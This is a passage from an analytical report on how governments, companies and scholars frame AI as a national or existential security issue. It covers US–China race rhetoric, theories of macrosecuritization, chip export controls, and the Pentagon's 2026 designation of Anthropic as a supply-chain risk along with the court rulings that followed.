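| Referent object | The United States | American-led AI "built on democratic principles" |
| Threat | Defeat by China in an "AI war" | Victory for authoritarian AI built under the Chinese Communist Party |
| Audience | Trump, in front of the newspaper's readers | Officials drafting the Action Plan |
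| Measures requested | A five-point plan to win | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, fewer copyright limits on training data |

Wang's advertisement follows the expected form of a securitizing move almost exactly. The word "war" implies an enemy and a contest that somebody will lose, and the plan offers a way out. In Floyd's terms, Wang was requesting securitization, and he addressed the request to Trump, who could act on it without asking many others. A private letter could have reached Trump, so the newspaper page was probably also meant for officials and lawmakers, who would see that somebody had publicly put the demand to the new president.

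OpenAI's submission is less dramatic in tone, and its requests are small compared with the threat it describes. Looser copyright rules would be a modest defence against an authoritarian government about to gain permanent control over the world's most powerful technology. None of the three requests in the table requires a government to break the rules that bind it. Companies routinely ask for permits, customers and favourable intellectual property law, and OpenAI would profit from all three even if China had no AI industry. The threat serves mainly to win priority for ordinary requests. Some of them may still be good policy, since data centres need electricity and a government may well benefit from using AI.

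OpenAI has also used a risk-based framing, in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on interviews with senior figures in national security, none of whom claimed to be able to predict how AI would affect relations between states. In one scenario, AI speeds up research on undersea sensors tenfold by 2030, making nuclear-armed submarines designed to hide for decades easier to detect. That would endanger nuclear deterrence, and so arguably survival, but the scenario has no enemy, and the paper calls for more research to reduce uncertainty. The danger is graver than any in the submission on the Action Plan. The framing probably differs because the submission asked officials for favourable decisions, while the paper was meant to inform them.

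### What word counts show

To study how common this language is, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five American texts from three groups: government bodies, technical and scientific organizations or experts, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They attached thirty labels, such as "militarization" and "regulation", to passages and counted how often each label appeared and which labels appeared together. Across all the texts, "security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times, "threat" 383 times and "adversary" 255 times.

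The two researchers found the sharpest contrast between two official documents. In the National Security Commission's report, which they list as its 2019 interim report, "militarization" made up 10.67% of all labels, against 1.60% in Biden's 2023 executive order. "Regulation" made up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. The commission's report also referred to China 696 times. The researchers concluded that defence and security bodies describe AI as a threat tied to an enemy, while the White House under Biden described it mainly as a risk to manage. Scientific organizations more often spoke of dangers to humanity as a whole. Two texts, one of them a 2024 State Department statement, treated AI as an ordinary political issue.

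The labels record what a document discusses, but not whether its writer was raising an alarm. The highest score for "militarization", 43.7%, belongs to *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a background paper by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress. Any paper on that subject would probably discuss armies. The researchers also looked for government documents that explicitly dealt with AI alongside national security, technological risks or emerging threats. Their collection can therefore show how officials talk when they discuss AI and danger, but it can't show much about how often they discuss AI in other terms.

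Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used a computer to compare official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025. They built a network for each jurisdiction by linking words that tended to occur within fifteen words of each other, then calculated three measures. Degree centrality is the share of other words in the network that a word is linked to. Eigenvector centrality is higher when a word's neighbours are well connected, and they used it to find the procedures and fields through which a government acts. Normalized pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, with 0 for chance and 1 for words that always occur together.

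| Measure | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | "high risk" (0.367) | "risk" (0.388) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | "conformity assessment" (0.455) | "education" (0.437) | "generated content" (0.484) |
| Closest companion of "safety" | "health" (0.517) | "robustness" (0.383) | "stability" (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang infer that the three governments use similar words for different things. European officials treat AI as a product that needs certification, American officials treat it as a system whose failures each sector should control, and Chinese officials treat it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. Language may partly explain the Chinese view. Chinese uses *anquan* for both safety and security, so one word has the associations that English splits between two, and the vocabulary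 itself partly connects technical safety with national security.

The study assumes that governments have already securitized AI, but its results fit that assumption poorly. Certification, product standards and sector-by-sector risk management are routine work for regulators. No rival power appears among the most central words in the American network, where "privacy" and "right" rank near the top. By this report's definitions, the European and American networks seem to show risk-based framing or ordinary politics. The researchers caution that policy texts record what governments plan, which may differ from what officials do.

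*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies advance the country's values and interests by building AI, as a theme in Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation* sorts 44 academic, policy and media documents from 2019 to 2025 into discourses of opportunity, risk and control, with no separate discourse on rivalry between states. Senators questioning executives evidently talk about national competition more than academics do in their articles.

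All of this evidence dates quickly. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells submitted their article in November 2024, so it could not cover Trump's second term. The American texts in Guo and Zhang's study include Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Neither study can show how American officials speak in 2026, but together they show that before 2025 those officials had no single way of talking about AI. They also provide a baseline for measuring what has changed since.

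Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells considered two explanations for the contrast in their data. An institution's mandate might determine its language, so that security bodies describe threats and the White House describes policy problems. Or the party in power might matter more, since most of the threat-based documents dated from Trump's first term. They had too few texts to decide, and one of Trump's own orders from 2020 fitted the second explanation badly. The 2025 Action Plan offers a rough test. The White House's mandate was much the same as before, but the plan described a race for global dominance, which favours the explanation based on who governs. However, Biden's officials talked constantly about China in private while publishing an order about risk, and a study of published texts would miss those conversations.

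### China's own securitization of AI

Speakers outside the United States have also presented AI as a security issue. Jinghan Zeng applied securitization theory to China in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), arguing that the central government describes AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. If he is right, the audience has a different role than in a democracy. China's leaders can adopt a plan without a vote, but they need thousands of officials and firms to put effort into it.

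Later statements fit this reading. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a Politburo study session in April 2025 at which Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology, urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of unprecedented risks. Chinese official language is strongest on the technologies that American export controls hurt most. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified at the House committee's April hearing, reports that China's latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome those controls, particularly in semiconductors. He compares China's effort to build a domestic chip industry to the Manhattan Project.

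The phrase "extraordinary measures" happens to match securitization theory's own term, but a planner may mean only a great deal of money by it. A break with ordinary politics is also harder to identify in a one-party state, where few rules reliably bind the leadership. The referent object, or the thing to be protected, is clearer in the Chinese case. Officials want to protect technological independence and social stability, and they describe the danger as dependence on a hostile supplier. They can securitize chips and online content without believing that the first country to build AGI will rule the others.

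### Is the race a fiction?

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a race to superintelligence, with lasting dominance as the prize, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes that conclusion along with a warning that China may start racing if the story takes hold. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and finds that the real contest over AGI is mostly between American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument combines a claim about why people tell the story with a claim about whether it is true. Either claim could be correct without the other, since people's motives for telling the story don't determine whether it is true.

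There is plenty of evidence that presenting frontier AI as a matter of national survival is useful to those who do it. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required safety tests of powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. Meta funded a group that ran advertisements about the AI race in 2025, and the group's chief executive argued that state AI laws would help China surge ahead. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told the publication Transformer it is an open secret in Washington that people can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

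Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same AI race, depending on what they sell. Anthropic, which builds models, wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls such controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's position suits its business, but we can't tell from that alone whether either believes what it says.

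Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the officials' views. Jason Matheny, who was involved in the Biden administration's chip controls, had studied threats to human existence at Oxford and served on the National Security Commission. Biden's senior officials were at least as preoccupied with China in private as in public, which is hard to explain if their public statements were only for show. Transformer suggests they may have absorbed their ideas from organizations with an agenda, and points to research centres and fellowships funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, so it has supported both the people who spread the idea of a race and the journalists who criticize it.

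Whether the claim is true depends on what China's leaders want. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals and public services, and Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and robots. Transformer adds that AI Plus, the government's main programme for spreading the technology, does not mention AGI, and that the new Five-Year Plan promises only to explore paths towards it. Spending also fits this account. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Beijing has also not brought the country's computing power under central control, which a serious state programme to build AGI would require.

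But China's official documents are an imperfect guide to its intentions. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and if the government saw them getting close, it could change its policy within months. It might also keep an AGI programme secret. China can also threaten an American lead without sharing American beliefs about AGI. In testimony urging Congress to act against China, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If AGI did confer a decisive advantage, a seven-month lead would leave the United States little room for error, whatever China had planned.

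The evidence of theft and evasion is stronger than the evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken more than a thousand files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. In March prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to the House Select Committee on China's account, no court has yet tested that allegation.

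The committee's most disputed evidence concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract its Gemini models' reasoning. These figures come from competitors of the accused, though OpenAI described similar activity on its platform. The committee wants prosecutors to treat such conduct as industrial espionage.

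Chan agrees that the campaigns are serious and should be stopped, but he denies that they fully explain China's progress. Distillation can improve a model only so far, and Chinese laboratories have published innovations that American researchers recognize as genuine. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, objects to the whole framing in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026). She points out that the legal status of distillation is unclear and that American companies have used similar methods on one another. In her view, Washington has turned a dispute about technique and intellectual property into one about national security, and such "excessive securitisation" could split the world into rival technological blocs. Her article does not address the fake accounts, which would be a problem under any definition of distillation.

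Espionage and smuggling cases show that Chinese companies want American technology and that some people will break the law to get it. Since companies also steal designs for turbines and seeds, these cases do not show that Beijing expects AGI to determine who rules the world. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors therefore have good grounds to reject the strongest version of the race claim, in which both governments are knowingly racing to build the same decisive weapon. But "fiction" is too strong a word for the whole rivalry, which includes real competition over chips, markets and military uses, and a good deal of theft.

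The strong version of the claim could still become true. Chan told the committee that American export controls had slowed Chinese AI in the short run but had also pushed Beijing into a national drive for its own chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared in AI. If China's government pooled the country's computing power under state control and restricted what its leading laboratories publish, that would be much better evidence of a race to AGI than anything American executives have said.

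## Is it the nation or humanity that is to be protected?

Officials who warn that China could win an AI race want to protect the United States, or at most the world's democracies. Many AI scientists fear that the technology could kill everyone. Some company executives have voiced both worries. The choice of referent object matters because each implies a different danger and so a different response. A government that fears a Chinese victory has a reason to build faster, whereas one that fears the technology itself has a reason to slow down and ask its rivals to do the same.

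### Security above the level of the state

Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, proposed the concept of macrosecuritization to fill a gap in their own theory. They had concentrated on what they call the middle level of world politics, where states and groups of similar size treat one another as friends or enemies. They expected most securitization to happen there because such groups easily come to see each other as threats, and because a speaker who wants to protect a single person or the whole world has trouble finding an audience. A president who warns the nation can address a legislature, an army and an electorate, but no equivalent audience exists for a warning on behalf of humanity. The closest is the United Nations, whose members are states.

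It is also harder to inspire loyalty to humanity than to a nation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, drawing on Buzan and Wæver, suggest that states and civilizations last longer as referent objects because they face a clearly defined outsider, which strengthens their members' sense of belonging. Humanity has no such outsider. A hostile AI system could in theory become one, but most people know AI as a product they use at work, so it would be less effective in that role than a foreign army.

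A macrosecuritization does not have to protect everyone. *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, Vuori's 2024 study of how China has responded to macrosecuritization, lists the four examples that Buzan and Wæver proposed: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the War on Terror. It also describes the kinds of universal claim that speakers make.

| Kind of claim | What is supposedly at stake | Examples |
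|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Beliefs that would improve life for everybody | Marxism, Christianity |
| Exclusive | The superior rights of one group | Nazism, imperial Japan's pan-Asian doctrine |
| Existing order | International institutions such as state sovereignty | Cross-border groups that undermine sovereignty |
| Physical threat | Humanity or the planet | Nuclear war, climate change, pandemics |

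Warnings that AI could cause human extinction belong in the last row. The argument that democracies must be first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) fits the first row better. Its proponents promise benefits to the whole world, but in practice they are asking one group of states to defeat another.

A successful macrosecuritization ties many smaller disputes together and gives them a common meaning. In Indonesia during the Cold War, the global struggle against socialism fitted a local way of talking about "bad elements" who endangered society. The War on Terror did not take hold there in the same way, although the United States was by then the world's strongest power.

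National emergencies are also a normal part of most legal systems, as Vuori points out, but an international declaration of a climate emergency does not automatically give any official new powers. A claim made on behalf of humanity can therefore be widely accepted and still fail the measures test, because no authority is ready to act on it.

### Sears and the record of failure

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked why states so often fail to act on dangers that could end civilization. He called this macrosecuritization failure. It occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action to survive it, but states do not do enough to reduce or remove the danger. Sears had just completed his dissertation on the question when he died in March 2023, and a memorial post, *Nathan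 A. Sears (1987–2023)*, reproduces the abstract.

Sears considered ten attempts to get states to act: on the international control of atomic energy, the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer, nuclear winter (the prediction that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests), global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the "climate emergency" and biodiversity loss. The attempts on ozone, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons succeeded at least in part.

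His explanation starts from the absence of a world government. Since nobody can take emergency measures on humanity's behalf, the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. In each case he found that an account in which humanity is at risk and states must restrain themselves together competed with a second in which the nation is at risk from its rivals and must strengthen itself. If the second account prevails among the great powers, they fear one another more than they fear the shared danger, and the attempt fails.

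According to Sears, three conditions influence which account prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much power domestic groups have over the government and what they want from it, and what leaders themselves believe about the threat. He studied in detail how these conditions affected the negotiations over atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards.

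In a separate paper he proposed calling a state a great power if it can endanger humanity. He compared eight leading states on nuclear war, climate change and AI, and only China, Russia and the United States qualified, which means the governments most able to destroy humanity are also the ones whose agreement it needs.

### Did the words do the work?

Sears's list usefully includes failures as well as successes, but its ten cases are not independent, because four concern nuclear weapons, two concern the climate, and the same few governments decided most of them. Of the three cases Sears studied in detail, atomic energy ended in failure, biological weapons ended in a treaty, and AI had no settled outcome when he wrote. A close comparison of so few cases can suggest a cause but can't establish one.

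Sears's definition also makes success hard to judge, because a warning succeeds only if the danger shrinks. A warning could persuade every great power and still count as a failure if they then chose a poor remedy. Vuori separates the acceptance of a claim from the results of the policy that follows. For example, the United States won wide international support for its War on Terror, but the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq exposed the limits of American power.

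Scholars also interpret the same history differently. According to *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has yet succeeded. Others may disagree about nuclear weapons, since only nine states have them. The record of the Biological Weapons Convention is just as ambiguous. It banned an entire class of weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly kept a very large programme after signing it.

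A more serious problem is that the great powers' interests may explain the pattern better than their words do. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that states first gave up biological weapons because of national security calculations and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, which looks like a case of states putting humanity first. The United States ended its own programme to make its adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons, and it lost relatively little because it already had nuclear weapons. One of the clearest successes in Sears's account therefore depended on the kind of thinking that he blames for failure.

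Atomic energy also fits an explanation based on interests. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under the control of an international authority. The Soviet government was unwilling to give up building a bomb until the Americans had given up theirs, and better speeches about the fate of humanity would not have changed the fact that only the United States had the bomb.

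Sears never claimed that words are enough on their own, and his three conditions include the balance of power and domestic interests. But the way leaders describe the danger may simply follow from those interests. To show that their descriptions matter in their own right, a researcher would need a case in which leaders began to describe the danger differently while interests stayed much the same. Leaders' beliefs seem the most promising place to look, because an accident or a change of president can alter them faster than the balance of power can shift.

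*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* offers another explanation for the failures, based on how the system of states treats time. A warning of extinction implies that humanity's time may be limited, but sovereign states rest on the assumption that political life will continue indefinitely. Policymakers therefore tend to "eternalize" the danger, treating it as something humanity can live with for ever. The article finds this tendency in the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and in the climate debates of 1987 to 1992.

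*Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) argues that nuclear-armed states are unwilling to disarm partly because of ontological security, the need to preserve a stable sense of who they are. A country that has long defined itself as a nuclear power would lose part of its identity if it disarmed.

Both theories, like Sears's, predict failure in the nuclear cases, so further failures will not show which of the three is right. Sears's theory has the advantage of also predicting when states will succeed. The evidence best supports a weaker version of his claim, that great powers seldom make large sacrifices for humanity's sake while they regard one another as the greater danger. If that is right, the prospects for AI depend heavily on what governments expect to gain from it. Restraint will seem as great a sacrifice as giving up the bomb did in 1946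 if they believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others, but a much smaller one if they see AI mainly as something that terrorists could misuse.

### An essay and a sentence

Most of the expert texts spoke of humanity, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells identify Leopold Aschenbrenner's long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) as an exception. The essay presents the United States as the representative of the free world and China as the main threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also note that Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in the subject because he founded an AI investment firm.

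His vocabulary reflects these priorities. He uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of his seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to the human species.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a feedback loop. He expects AI systems to become able to do AI research, which would accelerate progress until it produced superintelligence. He most fears that China will steal the weights of such a system just before this acceleration begins and start its own. He wants data centres cut off from outside networks, strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, and eventually a government project, because he doubts that private companies can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

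He does take the danger to humanity seriously. He argues that a lead of one or two years would give the United States time to be careful, while a lead of one or two months would force it to rush. He therefore sees American victory as the way to make AI safe for everyone.

But a lead improves safety only if the government is willing to use it up. Officials who have for years treated AI supremacy as necessary for national survival may find it very hard to stop for six months of testing. The Manhattan Project was started out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after the German programme had failed. Aschenbrenner's plan would require the government to securitize AI thoroughly and then set that attitude aside when tension is highest.

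His case against a pause is also partly circular. He says the United States cannot pause because of the threat to national security, but he argues that national security must come first because the United States cannot pause. He gives little attention to an agreement among governments, though he expects superintelligence to be extremely expensive to build, which would leave few projects for such an agreement to cover.

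Some of Aschenbrenner's opponents go further and call his essay a self-fulfilling prophecy, since officials who believe in a race will start one. This is possible but hard to demonstrate. The congressional commission on China made its Manhattan Project proposal later in 2024, but the timing does not show that Aschenbrenner influenced it. He can also reply that Chinese espionage predates his essay, and that a country cannot get rid of a real competitor by ignoring it.

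The best-known text that treats humanity as what must be protected is a single 22-word sentence, published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, although company executives rarely warn that their own industry's product might cause human extinction.

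Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the sentence as threat-based macrosecuritization, because it names extinction, calls for urgent action and compares AI with dangers that have justified exceptional measures. That classification seems too strong, because the sentence uses the word "risk", identifies no enemy and proposes no particular measure. A government could make preventing extinction a priority through ordinary politics, for example by funding research.

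They place longer statements by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, in the milder risk-based category. But the scientists who issued them at Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024 also warned of catastrophe and, unlike the signatories of the one-sentence statement, called for international governance.

The sentence does not even meet Sears's definition of a failed attempt, which requires the speaker to propose extraordinary action as a way to survive. Its brevity probably helped it attract signatures, since people who disagreed about every remedy could still agree that extinction would be bad. But it left governments with nothing specific to accept or refuse. *Situational Awareness*, by contrast, gives ministers a list of things to do.

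Some of those who signed the sentence have also warned about losing to China. They may be sincere about both, because a person can believe that AI might destroy humanity and that the danger is smaller if a careful company builds it first. But officials can act more easily on the warnings about China, because they know how to grant the requests that come with them, and granting them doesn't require anyone to stop building.

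### When national security protects everyone

A government that thinks only of its own country may still make other countries safer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a distinction from Buzan and Wæver to explain when this happens. The national and global levels reinforce each other if states agree on the danger and on what they need to protect, but conflict if each state sees the others as the danger.

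Biological weapons are a clear example of how protecting the nation and protecting humanity can support each other. Suppose the American government fears that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen. To protect Americans, it might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully. Everyone else would benefit too, because a virus released in Chicago would not stay in the United States. Other governments have the same motive, because every state wants to remain the only body on its territory that can use large-scale force. It is also easier to get one government to act than to convene nearly two hundred, so national measures can be a first step towards international ones, as they were for biological weapons in the Cold War.

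Protecting model weights can serve both the nation and humanity. The American government might order leading companies to improve their cybersecurity so that China can't copy their best models. The order would be aimed at a rival, but it would also make the models harder for criminals and terrorists to obtain, and might prevent AI progress from speeding up beyond anyone's control. Whether humanity gains overall depends on what the companies do with their protected models. If developers and officials take better security as permission to build faster and share less with outside scientists, the danger from the technology itself could grow even as the models become harder to steal.

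Protecting the nation and protecting humanity conflict most sharply over a preventive strike. If one country seemed close to a transformative AI system, others might bomb its data centres before it could gain a permanent advantage. Each government could claim to be acting for its own survival, and the result could be a war between nuclear powers. Milder forms of this conflict are more likely. Governments may turn AI into a weapon, spend increasingly heavily to compete, take less care over safety and refuse agreements that might hold them back.

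However, speaking for humanity would not rule out a strike. Someone who sincerely believed that a foreign data centre was about to produce a machine that would kill everyone would have a stronger reason to bomb it than someone who merely feared losing a lead. In both cases, much of the reason to strike comes from the belief that the danger is immediate and irreversible. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the choice of referent object matters less than how people describe the threat and which measures they adopt. That conclusion undermines any simple reading of Sears in which talk of the nation is harmful and talk of humanity is safe.

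One way to sort the measures is by whether a government would want its rival to copy them. The United States would be better off if China also put biological safeguards on its models. It would probably welcome Chinese precautions against terrorists stealing weights, though its own intelligence agencies might not. It would not want China to plan strikes on data centres in Virginia. Measures that a country would want its rival to copy can lead to agreements, even if officials adopted them for selfish reasons.

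### Who speaks for humanity?

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object that an appeal to humanity can also serve the powerful. They were responding to an article of the same name by Sears, which proposed a security policy with humankind as its referent object. They credit Sears with being among the first to think systematically about what security means in the study of existential risk, where other researchers had mostly assumed it was good. But they regard his proposal as itself a securitizing move.

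Their first concern is that someone has to decide what humanity is and what it needs. People who claimed to act for humanity or civilization have often excluded others from it, for instance by calling them savages. Even an inclusive definition can hide differences in who creates a danger and who suffers from it. In their view, a powerful state or group could present its own interests as humanity's, and protecting humanity could fall to a "global security elite" operating within existing international hierarchies.

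Hobson and Corry also doubt that a larger referent object alone can change the habits of national security. Those habits developed around sovereign states, which claim the right to decide when the rules no longer apply. Applied to the whole planet, they seem to require a planetary sovereign. The problem grows if the danger is a possible future harm rather than a visible attack, because possible harms are everywhere and the emergency need never end. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis. Bostrom considered the possibility that a future invention could let almost anyone destroy civilization, and Hobson and Corry think his reasoning leads to surveillance and preventive policing of the whole world.

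*Democratising Risk* makes a related criticism of existential risk research. It argues that one school of thought in the field speaks for all of humanity although most people do not share its values, and that this school is aligned with elites who contribute to the danger. The 2023 extinction statement gives this criticism some support. Several of its most prominent signatories run the companies that create the risk, and a safety regime that only large companies could afford to comply with might protect those companies' position.

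Nuclear disarmament raises a similar difficulty. *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* (2025) treats deterrence and the survival of humanity as rival securitizing moves and warns that putting humanity first would have significant drawbacks and create securitization risks of its own.

Sears (2020) offers a partial reply in *Existential security*. He expected nation states and global political institutions to provide security, with mutual restraint as one of his main methods, and did not propose a world sovereign. A treaty that limits what every signatory may build gives each government a way to check the others, so it need not concentrate power as a single global authority would. Putting the nation first could also concentrate power, since a country that won permanent military superiority through AI would hold more power over other people than any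 international inspector would.

The reply answers the fear of a world state better than it answers the complaint about who gets to decide. By Sears's criteria, the restraint would depend on agreement between the United States, China and Russia. Kenyans and Brazilians would have little more say over that agreement than over an American race to build superintelligence first, though they would be safer if the agreement held.

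## Which extraordinary measures have followed?

For most of what it has done about frontier AI in the name of national security, the American government has used powers that Congress granted years earlier, usually with other targets in mind. This makes it hard to say which measures are extraordinary. A government that relies on an existing law may not be breaking any rule, but it can apply the law to people Congress never considered, or use an emergency clause to skip the usual prior procedure. The airport waiting zones that Basaran studied raised the same difficulty.

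### Chip exports since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced chips for training AI, or the equipment to make them. The rules also covered many chips made abroad with American technology, and they stopped American citizens from helping certain Chinese factories. Earlier controls had mostly targeted particular military buyers, but these applied to all of China, partly because officials doubted they could keep chips sold to Chinese companies from reaching the Chinese army.

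The department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to restrict exports for national security reasons and frees it from the usual duty to consult the public first. It argued that the chips would help China develop advanced weapons and monitor its own population. The department was making a security claim about a named adversary, but it did not say that American survival was at stake. The controls drastically changed policy by ordinary legal means.

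The Biden administration tightened the rules in 2023 and proposed worldwide limits on chip sales in January 2025, which the Trump administration dropped that May. The Trump administration also blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but later allowed them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, if the government received 25%.

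*U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a year of escalation on both sides that ended in a fragile truce. By January 2026 the US administration had effectively paused new measures against China and was not retaliating even for Chinese cyberespionage. Congress was still working on tighter chip controls, and CNAS warned companies not to assume the truce would last.

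A government that takes a share of the revenue from a sale is weighing one good against another, as governments do in ordinary politics. Officials could defend the sales by saying that older chips do little harm and keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, but that argument weighs harms against benefits and is hard to reconcile with the claim that the country's survival depends on keeping China behind.

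### The Genesis Mission

Trump signed the Genesis Mission order on 24 November 2025. It directed the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, where researchers could train AI models and use them to speed up work in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology. In the order, he compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition and said the United States was in a race for global technology dominance. The following month the department announced agreements with twenty-four organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

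The comparison is mostly rhetorical. The president was directing a department he already controlled, within budgets that Congress sets, and the companies joined by agreement. Unlike its wartime model, the Genesis Mission is a public research programme whose stated aim is scientific discovery. It also falls well short of the programme to acquire AGI that the congressional commission on China had requested a year earlier. The mission therefore does not meet the test for extraordinary measures.

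### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was a much clearer departure from normal practice. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, the company's AI model, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company in July 2025. Throughout this period, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

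In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans.

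On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners if Amodei refused. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat treated the company as essential to national security, although the first treated it as a danger.

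At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted that Anthropic was putting American lives at risk and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. On 3 March he signed a formal determination, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave officials 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

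The Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels but instead invoked a rarely used statute, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for not buying Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out uses such as weapons development. Many of the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, so they could not rely on a product whose maker forbids that. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors.

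In fact it relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
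| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Court order blocks the designation | Designation in force, with a request for rehearing pending |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could get into Claude through a back door once the military installed it. During the case, the government abandoned that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic because of the company's hostile statements in the press.

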